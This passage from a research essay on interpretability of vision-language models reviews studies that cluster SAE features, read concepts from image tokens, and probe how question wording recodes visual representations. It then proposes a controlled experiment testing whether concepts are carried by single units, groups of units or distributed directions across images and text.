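A group can also be a convenient way to control a model, even if the model doesn't use it as a group. *NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a TopK SAE on image-token states in layer 8 of Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6. It calls the SAE's features "neurons", but each feature is a learned direction in the residual stream, not a unit of the model.

To group features, NeuronEye uses the language model Claude to give each feature a short label based on the image regions that most activate it. It then converts the labels into text vectors and divides the features into 64 clusters with similar labels. When a user asks a question, a small network called a router selects the relevant clusters. NeuronEye finds the image tokens where these clusters are most active and strengthens the corresponding information in them. In a later layer, it weakens the directions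 that dominate the image tokens.

On CV-Bench, a set of questions about counting, distance and position, the results for Qwen2.5-VL were:

| Version | Correct overall | Correct on distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| SAE features in random clusters | 78.6% | 76.6% |
| No SAE features, but with the later weakening step | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| SAE features in clusters of similar labels | 80.9% | 84.0% |
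| Full NeuronEye | 81.6% | 85.7% |

The control with random clusters shows that the extra components alone don't produce the gain. But it also leaves the router with little to learn. Claude used the clusters' descriptions to decide which ones were relevant to each training question, and a random mixture of features has no common theme for a question to match. The control therefore shows that NeuronEye needs meaningful clusters. But Qwen2.5-VL itself may not combine the features in a cluster, since features labeled "dog" and "puppy" would be grouped together even if the model never used them on the same image.

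Yan and colleagues also found that 64 clusters worked better than 32 or 128, a result that reflects their router as much as the model. NeuronEye raised LLaVA-1.6's accuracy by 12.1 percentage points on questions about spatial relations but lowered it by 8.3 points on counting. In a test with medical images, it made the answers slightly worse.

NeuronEye groups units by the similarity of their labels, so its groups are imposed on the model. Wang and colleagues' groups are partly discovered, because the units' activity determines their rank, but the cut-off determines how many units are in a group. A fully discovered group would have to emerge without labels or a fixed size, for example as units that, when removed together, have an effect that removing them separately doesn't predict.

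### Reading concepts from image tokens

Researchers can also look for concepts along directions without first assigning them to units. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, adapted a technique for language models called the Jacobian lens. For a layer of the image encoder or the language model, they measure how small changes in the layer's states affect the language model's final states, and average this over many questions about images. The result is a fixed matrix J for each layer. The score of a word for a state h is then:

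score = u · Norm(Jh)

Here u is the word's output vector and Norm is the model's last normalisation step. If "bicycle" ranks near the top of the vocabulary, Huang and Wang consider the concept readable from that state.

At first, the same uninformative words appeared near the top for different images. To correct this, they subtracted the average state for ordinary photographs before applying J. They could then read objects and colours from individual patches in the image encoder, before the language model had processed them. This helps explain why Schwettmann and colleagues found no related words near GPT-J's image tokens. An image token may contain a direction for "bicycle" that later layers can use, even if that direction does not resemble the word's input vector. However, the two studies examined different models, so the method may not be the only reason their results differ.

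Huang and Wang changed a concept by using the directions for a set of related words instead of a single name. They report that these changes could redirect answers that required several steps of reasoning, and that larger sets generally had stronger effects. Each direction already involves many coordinates, so these results are not evidence that a group of units encodes the concept. Larger sets may also change the state more. For example, pushing a state by the same amount along each of four perpendicular directions moves it twice as far as pushing it along one. A comparison of small and large sets would need to keep the total distance equal.

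The information researchers can read from an image token also depends on the question. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) put a question such as "How many shapes are red in the image?" before a picture of coloured shapes. They trained probes to tell whether the question referred to a given object. In Qwen2.5-VL, the probes were near chance in early layers and much better in middle and late layers. The probes stayed at chance in every layer when the text before the picture described the shapes without asking anything.

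Song and colleagues then averaged the difference between an object's states when the question referred to it and when it didn't. Adding this vector to another object's image tokens could make the model count that object too. Such changes succeeded in about 60% of counting questions and nearly always in two other tasks, while random vectors of the same length did consistently worse. Vectors computed from drawings also worked on photographs. The model therefore seems to represent "the question is about this object" with a direction that is largely independent of what the object is.

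A different prompt could also strengthen the concept itself. Asking the model to focus on shape increased the component of an object's states along the direction for its shape but had little effect on colour. The number of units needed to detect "heart" or "red" could therefore depend on the prompt's wording. Song and colleagues studied directions across whole states, so their results don't show whether the change affects a few units or many.

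### What the studies compare

The four measurements from the first section help to show how far these studies go:

| Study | Closest measurement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Schwettmann and colleagues | removal, for sets of up to 6,400 units | random units in the same layers |
| Pan and colleagues | concepts per unit, from scores for different nouns | random nouns, and random units for the noise test |
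| Wang and colleagues | concepts per unit, from membership in 80 groups | equally large groups chosen by older scores |
| Yan and colleagues | none, because they measure the benefit of adjusting clusters | random clusters of features |
| Huang and Wang | detection, along directions for words | sets of directions of different sizes |
| Song and colleagues | detection, using whole states | prompts without the task, and random vectors |

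None of these studies compares the best single unit, a group of units, a learned direction and a rotated basis for the same concept in both images and text. Such an experiment would mainly combine existing methods.

### A direct test

The inputs should come in pairs that differ only in the concept. For photographs, researchers could replace an object that the model recognises with background, as Schaumlöffel and colleagues did to create a control set. They kept only pairs in which the model found the object in the original but not in the altered version. For text, one sentence could say that a dog lay by the door and the other that a bag did, with a different replacement for the dog in each pair. Researchers should leave out photographs with the object's name written on them, since a unit might respond to the letters.

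The same question should follow each photograph or sentence. In these language models, later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so a question at the end can't change the states of the image tokens, as the question could in Song and colleagues' experiment. Researchers would record the feed-forward units at the object's image tokens, at the noun in the sentence, and at the last token before the answer. Stopping before the model writes anything would avoid the differences between captions that affected Wang and colleagues' groups.

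For each concept and layer, they would choose four kinds of candidate from the same training pairs:

1. **Best unit:** the unit whose activation best separates inputs with the concept from their partners.
2. **Group:** the best weighted sum of 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, chosen with a sparse probe.
3. **Learned direction:** the best feature of an SAE trained on the same units with ordinary images and text but no labels, with several random seeds.
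4. **Rotated basis:** the best axis, and the best sum of 2 to 16 axes, after a random rotation of the layer's activations, repeated for many rotations.

A probe that uses the whole layer would show how much information is available. The score could be the share of new pairs in which the input with the concept gets the higher value, with 50% expected by chance. This avoids setting a threshold, which might need to differ between photographs and sentences. The pairs must be new because there are so many units to choose from. If units were chosen and scored on the same 100 pairs, the best of 352,000 independent units that carry no information would get about 73 right by luck.

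To find out whether a model encodes a concept the same way in images and text, researchers should choose candidate units using only photographs and test them on sentences, then do the reverse. To catch polysemantic units, they should also test each candidate on all the other concepts and on a broad sample of images and text, including inputs that activate it only moderately.

For the removal test, researchers would replace a unit's activation on the input with the concept with its value on the input without it. Each token needs a counterpart in the other input. An altered photograph has the same number of image tokens as the original, and in sentences the replacement noun should have as many tokens as the noun it replaces. Researchers would replace each unit in a group alone, all of them together, and all but one. For a learned direction or a rotated axis, they would change only the component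 along it. As controls, they could use units outside the group with similar activations, and random directions that change the activations by the same total distance. Copying activations from the input with the concept to the one without it would show whether a candidate is enough to introduce the concept.

Experiments should measure the effect in log-odds, both for questions about the object's name and for questions about something that follows from it, such as whether the animal barks. A unit that only helps to write the word "dog" should affect the answer about the name but not the answer about barking.

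The main possibilities would then give different results:

| How the model encodes the concept | Detection | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for images and text | the best unit does nearly as well as groups, and better than rotated axes | removing it has most of the effect in both modalities |
| Several copies | the same | removing one has little effect, removing all has a large one |
| A few units jointly | a group does much better than any member or an equal number of rotated axes | removing one has most of the effect of removing all |
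| A direction across many units | the learned direction does better than small groups, and units do no better than rotated axes | changing the direction has more effect than removing a small group |
| Separate codes for images and text | candidates chosen in one modality fail in the other | removal affects mainly the modality used for selection |

Real concepts will probably fall between these rows, and where they fall may differ between layers. A group that detects a concept better than any of its members could also consist of units that each contribute independently. Removing all of them should then have an effect close to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

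The test is large but practical. A group of 16 units requires 33 removal runs for each pair, so 60 concepts with 100 new pairs each would take 198,000 runs for each modality and question, not counting controls. Each run needs only the probabilities for the first token of the answer, so a model with seven billion parameters would be small enough to use.
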